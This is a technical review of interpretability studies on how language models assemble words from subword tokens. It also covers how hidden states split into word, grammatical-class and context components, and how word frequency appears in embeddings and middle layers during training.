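For "ts" to become "cats", attention first has to connect "ts" with "ca". Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that this preference is visible in GPT-2's weights without running the model. GPT-2's first layer receives the sum of a token vector $e$ and a position vector, so its attention scores split into separate terms. One of them depends on the two tokens and, apart from a scaling factor, on nothing else:

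$$T^{ee}_{i,j} = \frac{e_i\, W^{QK} e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j},$$

where $W^{QK}$ combines a head's query and key weights and the $\sigma$ terms come from layer normalization. For the current token "iens", the earlier token with the highest value in two of the heads is "sap", as in "sapiens". In the best head, a token that combines with the current one outscores a token that doesn't 88% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Other terms favour nearby positions. Together they direct attention to tokens that are both close by and likely to belong to the same word.

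In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) also split single-token words, and they intervened in the computation to test what happens next. They measured success by "canonicity", the cosine similarity, at the second-to-last layer, between the state at the last piece and the state of the same word as a single token. "Poor" split into "po" and "or" has a canonicity of 0.91, but "error" split into "err" and "or" has only 0.48. Both end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first piece through attention. "Folder" and "food" both start with "fo", but "folder" scores 0.94 and "food" 0.51, so this difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

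Busigin and Pinter collected over 6,000 pairs of each kind for Llama 2 7B. They copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the failed run's final state moved towards the successful word. For pairs like "poor" and "error", copying the attention output of the second layer closed 53% of the gap, compared with about 6% for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". For pairs like "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

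Words split into more tokens take a few more layers to complete. Two-token words were 80% complete by layer 2 (counting from zero) and six-token words by layer 6, with the middle tokens passing information along. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. The number of layers depended on how the model handles word order. Models that rotate vectors inside attention needed 1 to 5 layers, while models with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, needed 5 to 10.

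Two studies disagree about the second step. Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward layers as retrieving a stored word. In 85% of cases, they found an update favouring the full word in those layers before the word became readable in the residual stream. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the feed-forward output by factors between 0 and 1, found that canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, and concluded that no discrete lookup takes place. This is weak evidence against a lookup, because shrinking a retrieved vector would also change the result smoothly.

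Canonicity also predicts how often the model continues a split word as it would the intact word. Among the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, the most likely next token matched that of the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. The failures don't follow grammatical boundaries. "Advanced" works when split into "ad" and "vanced" but fails when split into "advance" and "d", after which the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently processing "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

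The hidden state at layer 2 already shows whether a split succeeded. A single direction, the mean state of successful splits minus that of failed ones, ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in Wikipedia text. Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of cases, which makes the task easier. Their method also excludes words that the tokenizer always splits, because these have no single-token state for reference. For "northeastern", the Patchscopes result is more direct evidence.

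### Words from single letters

The most extreme split gives the model one letter per token. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed models multiple-choice questions in this form and compared each hidden state with the input embedding table. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tokens in the normal version of the text and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ contains the five closest tokens at every position of layer $\ell$, the recovery score is

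$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}.$$

This is a generous measure, since a question of 100 letters allows up to 500 guesses. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test counting a token only if it appeared at its own letters, and their main conclusions held. On an easy science test, the best layer of each model gave the following results:

| Model | Accuracy, normal input | Change with single letters | Recovery score |
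|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Across these models, better recovery in the hidden states does not correspond to a smaller loss of accuracy in the answers. Qwen has the lowest recovery score but loses the least accuracy. Within a model family, however, Yang and colleagues report that early recovery is associated with robustness.

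One experiment tested whether the models use the recovered words by removing them from the hidden states. From a chosen layer to the last, each state $h$ at the letters of a token $t$ was replaced with $h - \langle h, w_t\rangle w_t$, where $w_t$ is the token's row in the output matrix. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began late. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing those caused most of the drop in accuracy. Blocking attention among the letters of a word in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores.

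Anyone repeating this should scale $w_t$ to length 1, because otherwise the formula removes too much or too little. The recovery score uses the input table, while the removal uses the output table, and the two tables are the same only in some models.

### Traces of the pieces

If a model combined a word's tokens perfectly, two words that share a token would be no more similar than their meanings warrant. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025), in *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, tested this in 17 languages with word pairs such as French "aspirine" and "morphine", which both end in the token "ine". They placed each word in a question about its meaning and computed cosines between hidden states in layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used fastText, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector, as a reference.

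The similarity of Llama's hidden states correlated with fastText similarity at 0.26 for word pairs without a shared token and at 0.14 for pairs with one. The correlation was weaker for pairs with a shared token mainly because Llama's states were similar even for words that fastText places far apart. GPT-4o's ratings of how related two words are followed the same pattern. Their correlation with fastText similarity fell from 0.22 to 0.05 when the words shared a token.

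Haslett, Chan and Hsiao averaged the cosines between hidden states over all pairs of pieces, so the average included the comparison of "ine" in one word with "ine" in the other. Their result shows that a shared piece affects this average. It doesn't show that a shared piece affects the assembled word, as represented at its last piece, when two words share only their beginning, for example. The effect also rarely arises for common English words, since at most two of the 2,000 English pairs shared a token.

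Some of the extra similarity may reflect real similarity in meaning. According to Chen and colleagues, whose study is discussed below, Haslett and Cai (2025) found in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* that words that share a token are more closely related in meaning than words that share an equally long string. This holds even for pairs like "purse" and "bursary", which share no meaningful part today. A study of shared tokens therefore has to control for real similarity in meaning.

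In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) studied Chinese characters. Many contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at the meaning, such as "horse" in the character for "camel". Computers store most characters as three bytes, and those with the same radical often begin with the same bytes, which tokenizers may turn into a shared token. Characters with different radicals can also share a token, as when GPT-4o's tokenizer gives "camel" and "tailbone" the same first token, although their radicals are "horse" and "bone".

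Haslett compared pairs of characters that shared the radical, the first token, both or neither, and included fastText similarity in the statistical model. On a scale from 1 to 5, a shared first token raised the similarity rating by 0.59 for GPT-4, 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 70B. A larger vocabulary doesn't solve the problem, because the models did worse on characters encoded as a single token, where the input doesn't show the character's parts, than on characters split into three tokens. These results come from the models' answers, so they don't show at which layer or position the shared token has its effect.

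Models have no stored meaning for invented words. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, asked five models which of two made-up Italian words was closer in meaning to a real one, and compared their choices with those of 60 Italian speakers. The models agreed with individual people 48.5% to 58.8% of the time, where chance is 50%, while fastText reached 66.3%. The people often disagreed with each other, so even a model that always picked the majority answer would have matched only about 71% of their choices. When the models instead chose which real word was closer in meaning to an invented one, the best reached 59.7%, about the same as fastText.

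Chen and colleagues suggest tokenization as one explanation. FastText uses all overlapping letter strings in a word, but a language model's input contains only one split of the word. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "mesetta" into "mes" and the Italian diminutive ending "etta", but it cuts "silargloipe" into four pieces that contain no such clue. The other possible explanation is a shortage of Italian training data. Minerva 7B, the only model trained mainly on Italian, was also the only one that beat chance with invented options. The experiment didn't vary how words were split, so it can't separate the two explanations.

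### Casing, spaces and misspellings

Small changes in spelling can replace all of a word's tokens. Most vocabularies also contain many words twice, with and without a leading space. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) cites a finding that capitalized and lower-case variants have unrelated embedding vectors. *Lost in Space* (2025) compared the embeddings of tokens with and without a leading space, and found that the pairs are slightly more similar in larger models. Both findings describe vectors before any layer has processed them.

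The best test of deeper layers again comes from Kaplan and colleagues. They misspelt words by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one, then looked for the correct word in the hidden state of the last token. At the best layer, the correct word was the closest vocabulary entry for about 40% of the misspelt words, half the rate for correctly spelled words that were forcibly split. It was the closest entry in at least one layer for 66% of the misspelt words, compared with 93.2% of the correctly spelled ones. The model therefore recovers the correct word from many misspellings, but less often than from unusual splits. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) also identified individual feed-forward units that respond to typos, and more strongly to sixteen typos than to one.

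Hidden states may shift after a typo only because the model can no longer answer the question correctly. To control for this, *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) compares misspelt questions with both their clean versions and clean questions that the model gets wrong.

The effect of changing how words are split varies more in models' answers than the hidden-state results might suggest. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its performance across 20 benchmarks when the same text was split into tokens at random. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated this kind of test in 27 languages. Average performance fell by 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B, and the drop was larger in languages with more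 tokens per word. Searches for matching sentences across languages also got worse, so the effect extends to text embeddings.

The effect of changing how a word is split also depends on the task. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found that changing the split lowered a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 29.8% on tasks about the letters inside words, where the split is most likely to matter. Fine-tuning the model on randomly split text made its accuracy nearly constant across splits.

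### Choosing the position to read

To represent a split word in a causal model, a researcher should use the state at its last piece, from a layer after the model has combined the pieces. For long words in Llama 2 7B, this is layer 6 or later. The embedding comparison works best around layer 15 and gets worse after that, possibly because the state shifts towards the next word. Models with learned position vectors may need about ten layers, so testing several depths is safer than copying a layer number from another model.

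Averaging the hidden states of a word's pieces is a poor way to represent the word. The state at "n" in "northeastern" reflects only "n" and the preceding text, and if two words share a piece, its state goes directly into both averages. Mean pooling over a whole text has the same weakness and also gives a four-piece word four times the weight of a one-piece word.

A token-identity probe will often fail at the last piece of a split word, even though the complete word is easy to decode there. A study that scores all positions together should therefore report results for these last pieces separately. It should also check how many words the model has assembled, using the repetition prompt for words that are always split or canonicity for words that also exist as one token. The same cosine can compare "Hawaii" with "hawaii" at their last pieces in an otherwise identical sentence.

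## Dividing a word's representation into word, grammar and context

Hidden states taken from the last token of "walk" differ from one sentence to the next. A probe can show whether the word can be read from them, but not how much of their variation comes from the word, its grammatical use or the surrounding text. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured these shares in *Everyone Was Right* by averaging hidden states over many sentences and comparing the averages. They wanted to know whether "walk" as a verb has its own representation, beyond what "walk" in general and verbs in general contribute. Linguists have long asked the same question about human memory.

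### The decomposition

The method needs words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" and "cut", which can both be nouns or verbs. For each word $i$ and class $c$, let $M[i,c]$ be the average of the hidden states over all occurrences. This average has four parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c).$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average over all words and classes. The item component $\alpha(i)$ is the word's mean minus $\mu$, and the class component $\beta(c)$ is the class mean minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma(i,c)$ is what remains after subtracting these three terms.

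Suppose that hidden states have two coordinates and that the averages are as follows:

| | Noun | Verb | Word mean | Item component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (5, 1) | (5, 3) | (5, 2) | (2, −0.5) |
| cut | (1, 1) | (1, 5) | (1, 3) | (−2, 0.5) |

The grand mean is (3, 2.5). The noun mean is (3, 1) and the verb mean is (3, 4), so the class components are (0, −1.5) and (0, 1.5). For "walk" as a verb, the grand mean, word component and class component add up to (3, 2.5) + (2, −0.5) + (0, 1.5) = (5, 3.5). The actual average is (5, 3), so the interaction is (0, −0.5). The interaction is nonzero because the second coordinate shifts by 2 between noun and verb for "walk" but by 4 for "cut", and the class component can only represent the average shift of 3.

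The size of a component is its squared length, summed over the four cells of the table. This gives 4 × 4.25 = 17 for the item component, 4 × 2.25 = 9 for class and 4 × 0.25 = 1 for the interaction. Their shares of the total, 27, are 0.63, 0.33 and 0.04.

The paper's results fit a sum over cells. Its text describes a sum over each component's "vectors", which could also mean counting each word and each class only once. With 78 words and two classes, the class component would then have 2 vectors and the interaction 156, and the class share in the smallest model would be about 0.002. The paper reports 0.07, which rules this reading out.

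### Why the data are split in two

Each average covers a limited number of sentences, so it contains some noise from their particular contexts. The interaction is a remainder, so it includes part of this noise. Because a squared length is never negative, the noise makes the interaction look larger than it is, even when the true interaction is zero.

Houghton and colleagues therefore divide the occurrences at random into two halves and decompose each half separately. If the two estimates of the interaction are $\gamma + e_1$ and $\gamma + e_2$, with independent errors that average zero, then

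$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\gamma+e_1)\cdot(\gamma+e_2)\big] = \lVert\gamma\rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\gamma+e_1\rVert^2 = \lVert\gamma\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_1\rVert^2.$$

The dot product of the two estimates has no noise term. For example, a word with no interaction might have estimates of (0.3, −0.2) in one half and (−0.1, 0.4) in the other. The squared lengths are 0.13 and 0.17, but the dot product is −0.11. Other words give positive dot products, and over many words the positive and negative values cancel. The same calculation gives the sizes of the item and class components. Repeating the split 200 times gives a confidence interval for each.

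The split removes only accidental differences between contexts. Nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to" in both halves, so this difference needs a separate check.

### Testing the method on known structure

Houghton and colleagues first tested the measurement on 252,000 sets of synthetic vectors whose components they had chosen. With 24 observations per cell and at least 768 dimensions, the median estimate of the interaction share was 0.101 when the true share was 0.100. The estimate barely changed when the variance from context was 50 times the variance between words and classes. When the vectors contained no interaction, they found a false one in about 5% of runs, as expected with a 95% interval.

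Estimates from small samples are less reliable. With 10 observations per cell, one run in twenty gave an interaction share above 0.064 although the true value was zero. Some of these runs used vectors with as few as 8 dimensions, so the figure probably overstates the problem for language models, whose hidden states have far more dimensions.

They then trained small neural networks on artificial languages with 60 word forms, 4 classes and 400 contexts. Four effects determined the probabilities of the next token: the word, the class, the interaction between word and class, and the context. They varied the strength of these effects, the width of the network and its activation function, for a total of 37,800 training runs. A stronger effect in the language led to a larger corresponding component in the hidden layer, and wider networks represented more of the interaction.

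Some networks also developed an interaction that the language did not contain. Among networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the interval excluded zero in 45% of runs where the language had no interaction. The median share at the largest width was only 0.0056. Networks with a purely linear hidden layer cannot develop such an interaction.

ReLU can create an interaction between word and class even when their contributions to a unit's input simply add. For example, if a word and a class each contribute +1 or −1, the four possible sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and ReLU turns them into 2, 0, 0 and 0. No sum of a word effect and a class effect can produce those four values. A small interaction in a language model could therefore come from its architecture, even if nothing about the words is irregular.

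### Results for six language models

Houghton and colleagues used 41,095 annotated English sentences for the language models. They found 78 word forms that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, and 49 nouns that occur at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object. They counted "walk" and "walking" as different forms because otherwise the noun and verb averages could contain different tokens. The typical word has 15 to 19 occurrences per class.

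Three of the models are OPT-BabyLM models, trained on a 100-million-word corpus of the kind of language children encounter. The other three belong to the Pythia family and saw about 100 times as much text. For part of speech, the last layer gave these results:

| Model | Item share of the averages | Item, % of all variation | Class, % | Interaction, % | Context, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 0.83 | 36.3 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 56.4 |
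| BabyLM 350M | 0.81 | 31.2 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 61.6 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 0.84 | 25.8 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 69.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.69 | 22.4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 67.6 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.66 | 20.3 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 69.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.67 | 18.8 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 72.0 |

The item share of 0.66 to 0.85 describes the averages $M[i,c]$, from which averaging has already removed most of the effect of context. In the hidden state of a single occurrence, the item component accounts for only 19% to 38% of the variation, and 56% to 72% is specific to the context. (These ranges include grammatical role. For part of speech alone, the item component accounts for 19% to 36%.)

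Quoting only the item share of the averages would make the word look two to four times as important as it is in an actual hidden state. It would also hide that the item component's part of all variation falls from 36% to 26% as the BabyLM models get larger, because the item share of the averages stays near 0.83. The larger figures are suitable for someone who averages a word's hidden states over many sentences to get one vector per word, but anyone comparing individual hidden states needs the smaller ones.

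The table also shows how much the split matters. If context accounts for about 60% of the variation, averaging 18 occurrences still leaves noise equal to about 3% of the variation. Roughly half of that noise would be counted as part of the interaction, which was measured at only 2% to 8%.

For grammatical role, the item share of the averages is 0.83 to 0.90. The interaction share is 0.05 to 0.09, compared with 0.10 to 0.25 for part of speech. (The paper's main text swaps the two categories' ranges for the class component. The appendix correctly gives 0.05 to 0.10 for part of speech and 0.04 to 0.08 for role.) Houghton and colleagues suggest that part of speech is more tied to individual words. Differences in meaning could also explain its larger interaction share, because "train" as a verb has little to do with "train" as a noun, while the noun means the same thing as subject or object.

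The interaction share is below 0.01 before the first layer and grows to between 0.05 and 0.24 in the last layer. It has to start near zero because a token's starting vector is the same whether the word is a noun or a verb. In Pythia, a starting share slightly above zero is expected because "Walk" and "walk" count as one item but are different tokens.

### Other evidence on the share of context

Hidden states can be divided into word and context parts without using grammatical classes. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, grouped about 12 million hidden states by token and split their variance into a part between tokens and a part within tokens. In BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and GPT-2, the within-token share of the variance grew with depth. Their sample covers about 24,000 tokens, so the growing influence of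 context isn't limited to words that can be both noun and verb. All six models they studied had fewer than a billion parameters.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) grouped hidden states near the end of the network by the next token instead of the current one. In all models except GPT-2 XL, 79% to 91% of the variance remained within these groups, so the next token doesn't account for most of the context share either. The studies used different models and texts, so subtracting one set of percentages from the other would be meaningless.

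The context share also depends on how varied the contexts are. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studied models that infer a hidden task from a sequence. The task and the current token together explained most of the variance once the sequence was long enough. Ordinary text has no single hidden task, and any one label leaves much more of its variation unexplained.

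### How the components overlap

The sizes of the components don't determine whether they lie in different directions. In the "walk" and "cut" example, the class component lies entirely along the second coordinate. The item vector (2, −0.5) has a squared length of 4.25, of which 0.25 is along that coordinate, an overlap of 6%. A random direction in two dimensions would overlap with it by 50% on average.

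In the six language models, the overlap between item and class was between 0.3% and 0.7%. This is small, though 4 to 13 times the overlap expected between random directions in a space with as many dimensions. Removing the class direction leaves more than 99% of the item component intact, so a researcher can remove the shared noun-verb difference without losing the information specific to each word.

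The interaction overlaps more with the item and class components. For part of speech, 11% to 24% of the interaction lies in the space they span, compared with 2% to 6% by chance. For grammatical role, the figure is 7% to 18%.

Removing the class direction does not remove all information about class. Houghton and colleagues removed it from every hidden state in the last layer of the largest model in each family, then trained a separate probe for each word to distinguish its two uses. The probes were right 90% and 94% of the time for part of speech and 80% and 84% for grammatical role, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%. Some success was expected, because an interaction is by definition a difference between a word's two uses. Their accuracy also shows that this difference is large enough to detect in single occurrences, despite the variation from context.

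Part of that difference could still come from the words before the target, such as "the" and "to". To check this, Houghton and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the state of the preceding word, using a linear map fitted on other words. This prediction accounted for 8% to 21% of the interaction in the last layer. Using a nonlinear map changed this share by at most 3 percentage points.

These results cover only English, 78 and 49 words, and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Houghton and colleagues also divided each hidden-state coordinate by its standard deviation to keep outlier dimensions from dominating the result. Without this rescaling, the interaction share for part of speech changes very little, but the class share in Pythia 1.4B rises from 0.09 to 0.12 and the overlap between item and class rises from 0.6% to 2.3%. A cosine between ordinary hidden states uses the original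 values and includes the grand mean, so these percentages don't measure how much of a cosine comes from the word.

### Separating a word's form from its stable meaning

The item component contains everything that stays the same when "walk" changes from noun to verb, including the token itself, the idea of moving on foot and the kinds of text in which the word tends to occur. The 19% to 38% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the constant contribution of the word's form than to an estimate of it.

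Researchers can use synonyms and words with several meanings to separate form from meaning. *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (2021) tested, for example, whether "coach" meaning a vehicle is closer to "bus" than to "coach" meaning a trainer. *Lost in Context?* (2022) also compared words after hiding them from the model, so that any similarity had to come from the context.

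Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, applied a complete version of this design to nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings from a corpus annotated by hand. They then compared sentence pairs in four conditions: same word and same meaning ($S_{11}$), same word and different meaning ($S_{10}$), different word and same meaning ($S_{01}$), and both different ($S_{00}$). Each $S$ is an average cosine similarity. Their lexical contribution ratio is

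$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{10} - S_{01}}{S_{11} - S_{00}}.$$

Suppose that a shared form adds $f$ to the similarity, a shared meaning adds $m$, and the two effects simply add up. The ratio is then $(f-m)/(f+m)$, and the form's part of the combined effect is

$$\frac{f}{f+m} = \frac{1+R_{\text{lex}}}{2}.$$

Applying this to the published ratios gives the following values from the first layer to the last:

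| Model | First layer | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

A shared form contributes more than a shared meaning at every depth in the table, though the difference shrinks after the first layer. Llama 2 70B has an average ratio of 0.45, which corresponds to about 0.73. These figures can't safely be used to estimate how much of the item component is due to form, because Ait Hou and Hwa measured activations inside the feed-forward networks, not hidden states, and a cosine is not a share of variance. If the same balance did hold for the item component, form would account for well over half of it.

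The values may also be too high. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, which lowers $S_{01}$, and two meanings of one word are often related, which raises $S_{10}$. Ait Hou and Hwa reduced the second problem by choosing meanings that lie far apart in a lexical database. They found usable synonyms for only 251 of the 407 words. They also report that the departure from simple addition is below 0.04 in every model, but this isn't a tight limit, since all four conditions in Llama 2 70B lie within about 0.09 of each other.

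Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, controlled form and meaning during training instead. They replaced half the occurrences of two unrelated words, such as "marmelade" (their spelling) and "structure", with one invented word, "structalade", and trained small GPT-2 models on the result. The invented word then had two meanings and an exact synonym for each. When a sentence also contained one of the synonyms, the middle-layer state at the end of the sentence moved towards that synonym's meaning.

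Some of this movement could come from shared wording, because the sentence with the synonym and the sentence it was compared with both contained "marmelade". But invented words that merged two similar words, such as "mango" and "papaya", showed no movement despite the same overlap. The two words in each of these pairs may have been too close together for a shift to show.

Translations are another way to keep meaning fixed while changing the form. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, translated about 2,000 English sentences into six languages and averaged the hidden states of the translations in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The average $T$ should contain the shared meaning but little of any one language's wording. To remove this meaning from the English sentence's vector $X$, they subtracted its projection onto $T$:

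$$X - \frac{X \cdot T}{\lVert T \rVert^2}\,T.$$

This strongly affected the similarity between English sentences and their paraphrases, but hardly affected the similarity between sentences with the same grammatical structure. The experiment compares whole sentences, so it does not measure the contribution of a single word's form. A version for words could average the states of the word for "walk" in several languages and examine what remains of the English state after subtracting that average. It would also have to subtract the average difference between English and the other languages, because otherwise the remainder would partly reflect which language the word belongs to.

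A third approach uses the model's own weights. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified some attention heads that copy word meanings and others that copy exact tokens. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) added up the weights of 80 heads of each kind in Llama 2 7B and used the resulting matrices to transform hidden states. It tested the transformed states on analogies such as "Athens" − "Greece" + "China", where the nearest word should be "Beijing". Accuracy was 47% with the original hidden states and 80% after the meaning-based transformation. The token-based transformation worked better for most analogies about spelling, such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing".

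Reducing either transformation from 4,096 dimensions to 256 did not lower accuracy. So form and meaning are at least partly separable within the same hidden state, although the analogies don't measure how much of the item component is form and how much is meaning.

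## Finding word frequency in embeddings and hidden states

Some of what stays constant in a word's hidden states reflects how common the word is. The model's input for "hedgehog" is only a row number in the embedding table, so any sign that the word is rare must come from the trained weights. Such a sign can appear as early as the embedding table. It should also appear at the output, because common words are the best predictions when the context gives little information about what comes next.

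### Frequency in the embedding table

Papadimitriou and Prince followed the embedding tables of two models through training, using 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. Their method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), takes two descriptions of the same items and compares the distances each gives between the items. The descriptions can therefore be of different kinds, such as a vector of 5,120 numbers and a position in a frequency list.

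For every pair of words, they computed a distance between the two embeddings, which was one minus the correlation between the rankings of their coordinates. They also computed how far apart the words are in the frequency list, so that the most common word and the third most common have a distance of 2. Kendall's $\tau$ then measures how well the two sets of distances agree:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

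Ignoring ties, $C$ is the number of comparisons between two word pairs in which the same pair is further apart in both sets, and $D$ is the number in which the order is reversed.

Agreement with frequency rank grew steadily throughout training, while other kinds of structure appeared much sooner. Agreement with human judgements of word similarity came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 steps, and most measures of grammatical structure in Pythia peaked around 15% of the way through training.

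Agreement with distances based on raw counts instead rose and fell during training. Word pairs that are farther apart in rank are often closer in count. If the top word occurs a million times and Zipf's law holds exactly, the words at ranks 1 and 2 are 1 rank and 500,000 occurrences apart, while those at ranks 100 and 1,000 are 900 ranks but only 9,000 occurrences apart. So the table spaces words much more evenly than raw counts would. The logarithm of frequency, which most of the studies below use, would also space them more evenly, but Papadimitriou and Prince didn't test it.

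They also used RSA to see when groups of words settle. They split the 1,000 most common words into groups of 100 by frequency, and compared each group's distances at each checkpoint with those at the end of training. The 100 most common words settled clearly earlier than the next 100. However, common words changed less per occurrence than rarer ones.

Before training, the table contains only random numbers, so any agreement between the first and last checkpoints is left over from the random start. The top 100 words showed no such agreement, but most of the groups in ranks 101 to 1,000, which are still everyday words, kept some. The evidence for really rare words is more anecdotal. The word pairs that moved closest together after step 20,000 were mostly technical nouns and their plurals, such as "redshift" and "redshifts", so the model was still learning that these forms belong together long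 after its common words had settled.

### Why common tokens settle first

The simplest explanation is the number of updates, since an input row normally gets one only when its token is in the batch. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, calculated how often this happens. If a token makes up a share $f$ of the text, and training takes $S$ steps with $B$ sequences of $T$ tokens each, the expected number of updates is

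$$\mathbb{E}[N] = S\,\big(1 - (1-f)^{BT}\big).$$

A rare token gets about as many updates as it has occurrences, $S f B T$. In their example, with 200 billion training tokens and batches of 16,384, the rarest token gets about 1,660 updates. They give 1.66 billion for the most common tokens, but this figure counts occurrences. No row can get more updates than the run has steps, which is about 12.2 million. The most common tokens therefore get about 7,400 times as many updates as the rarest. Their estimate of six orders of magnitude for a similar comparison is a ratio of frequencies, not updates.

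The gap in updates also depends heavily on batch size. With 4 million tokens per batch, the same run would take 50,000 steps. The common token would get an update at every step and the rarest token at about 1,630 of them, so the common token would get only about 30 times as many updates.

Pythia's training batches contain about 2 million tokens. Under Zipf's law, a word at rank 1,000 would occur about 180 times in each batch, so its row gets an update at practically every step, just like the row for "the". Since the two rows get about the same number of updates, the explanation for why they behave differently has to involve the size of the updates.

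Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, provide the theory for this. They treat training as a continuous process called gradient flow, in which each embedding moves in the direction that lowers the average loss. Let $r_\alpha$ be the probability that a random position in a sequence of length $L$ contains token $\alpha$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input vector at that position. It follows from their definitions that the embedding $w_\alpha$ moves as

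$$\frac{dw_\alpha}{dt} = -L\, r_\alpha\, \mathbb{E}[\,g \mid \alpha\,].$$

If two tokens have the same average gradient per occurrence, the embedding of one that is ten times as common moves ten times as fast. The gradient contains the difference between the actual next token and the predicted probabilities, which averages closer to zero as the predictions improve. This happens earlier for a common token, so its later occurrences change its embedding little. This explanation is consistent with both of Papadimitriou and Prince's findings, that common tokens settle earlier and change less per occurrence.

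Yao and colleagues' main result is that when the initial weights are small, an embedding first reflects which tokens tend to follow its token regardless of context, then how this depends on one context token, then on several. This happens because each additional context token adds another embedding as a factor in the gradient. If embeddings have a size of 0.01, a term with two such factors is a hundred times smaller than a term with one. In a model trained on addition, the embeddings of the numbers first lined up in numerical order and only later separated into odd and even. Since a rare token's embedding moves more slowly, it would presumably stay longer in the stage where context doesn't matter.

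Real training differs from this theory because most developers use the Adam optimizer, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so gives rare tokens relatively larger steps. Learning speed is then no longer proportional to frequency, but measurements still show that it rises with frequency. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) estimated when a model learns each token and found that the average learning time falls steadily as frequency rises. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), training updates ran mainly along the surface that existing representations form. This tendency was strongest for frequent tokens and generally stronger early in training.

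A larger vocabulary makes the problem worse because it spreads the same text over more rows. *Beyond N-gram* (2026) counted the updates to each row after 100 million tokens. In a table with 32,000 rows, 97.6% had received more than 100 updates, compared with 7.3% in a table with 2 million rows.

Frequency also affects the length of embeddings, which RSA with ranked coordinates can't detect. In a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model, Jaiswal and colleagues found that average length rises steadily from rare to common tokens. As training continued, the embeddings of common tokens grew longer and those of rare tokens shrank. Weight decay would shrink the embeddings of rare tokens, because it reduces all weights slightly at each step and these embeddings seldom get a strong gradient. Of the frequency measurements, embedding length takes the least computation, since it requires only the embedding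 table and token counts.

### Frequency in the middle layers

Hidden states in the middle layers depend on context, so a researcher needs a measure that works on single occurrences. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the hidden states of each layer. For a state $y$, the distance from the centre of this distribution is

$$d^2 = (y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu),$$

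where $\mu$ is the average state and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Directions in which hidden states vary a lot count for less. A high $d$ means that the state is unusual for its layer.

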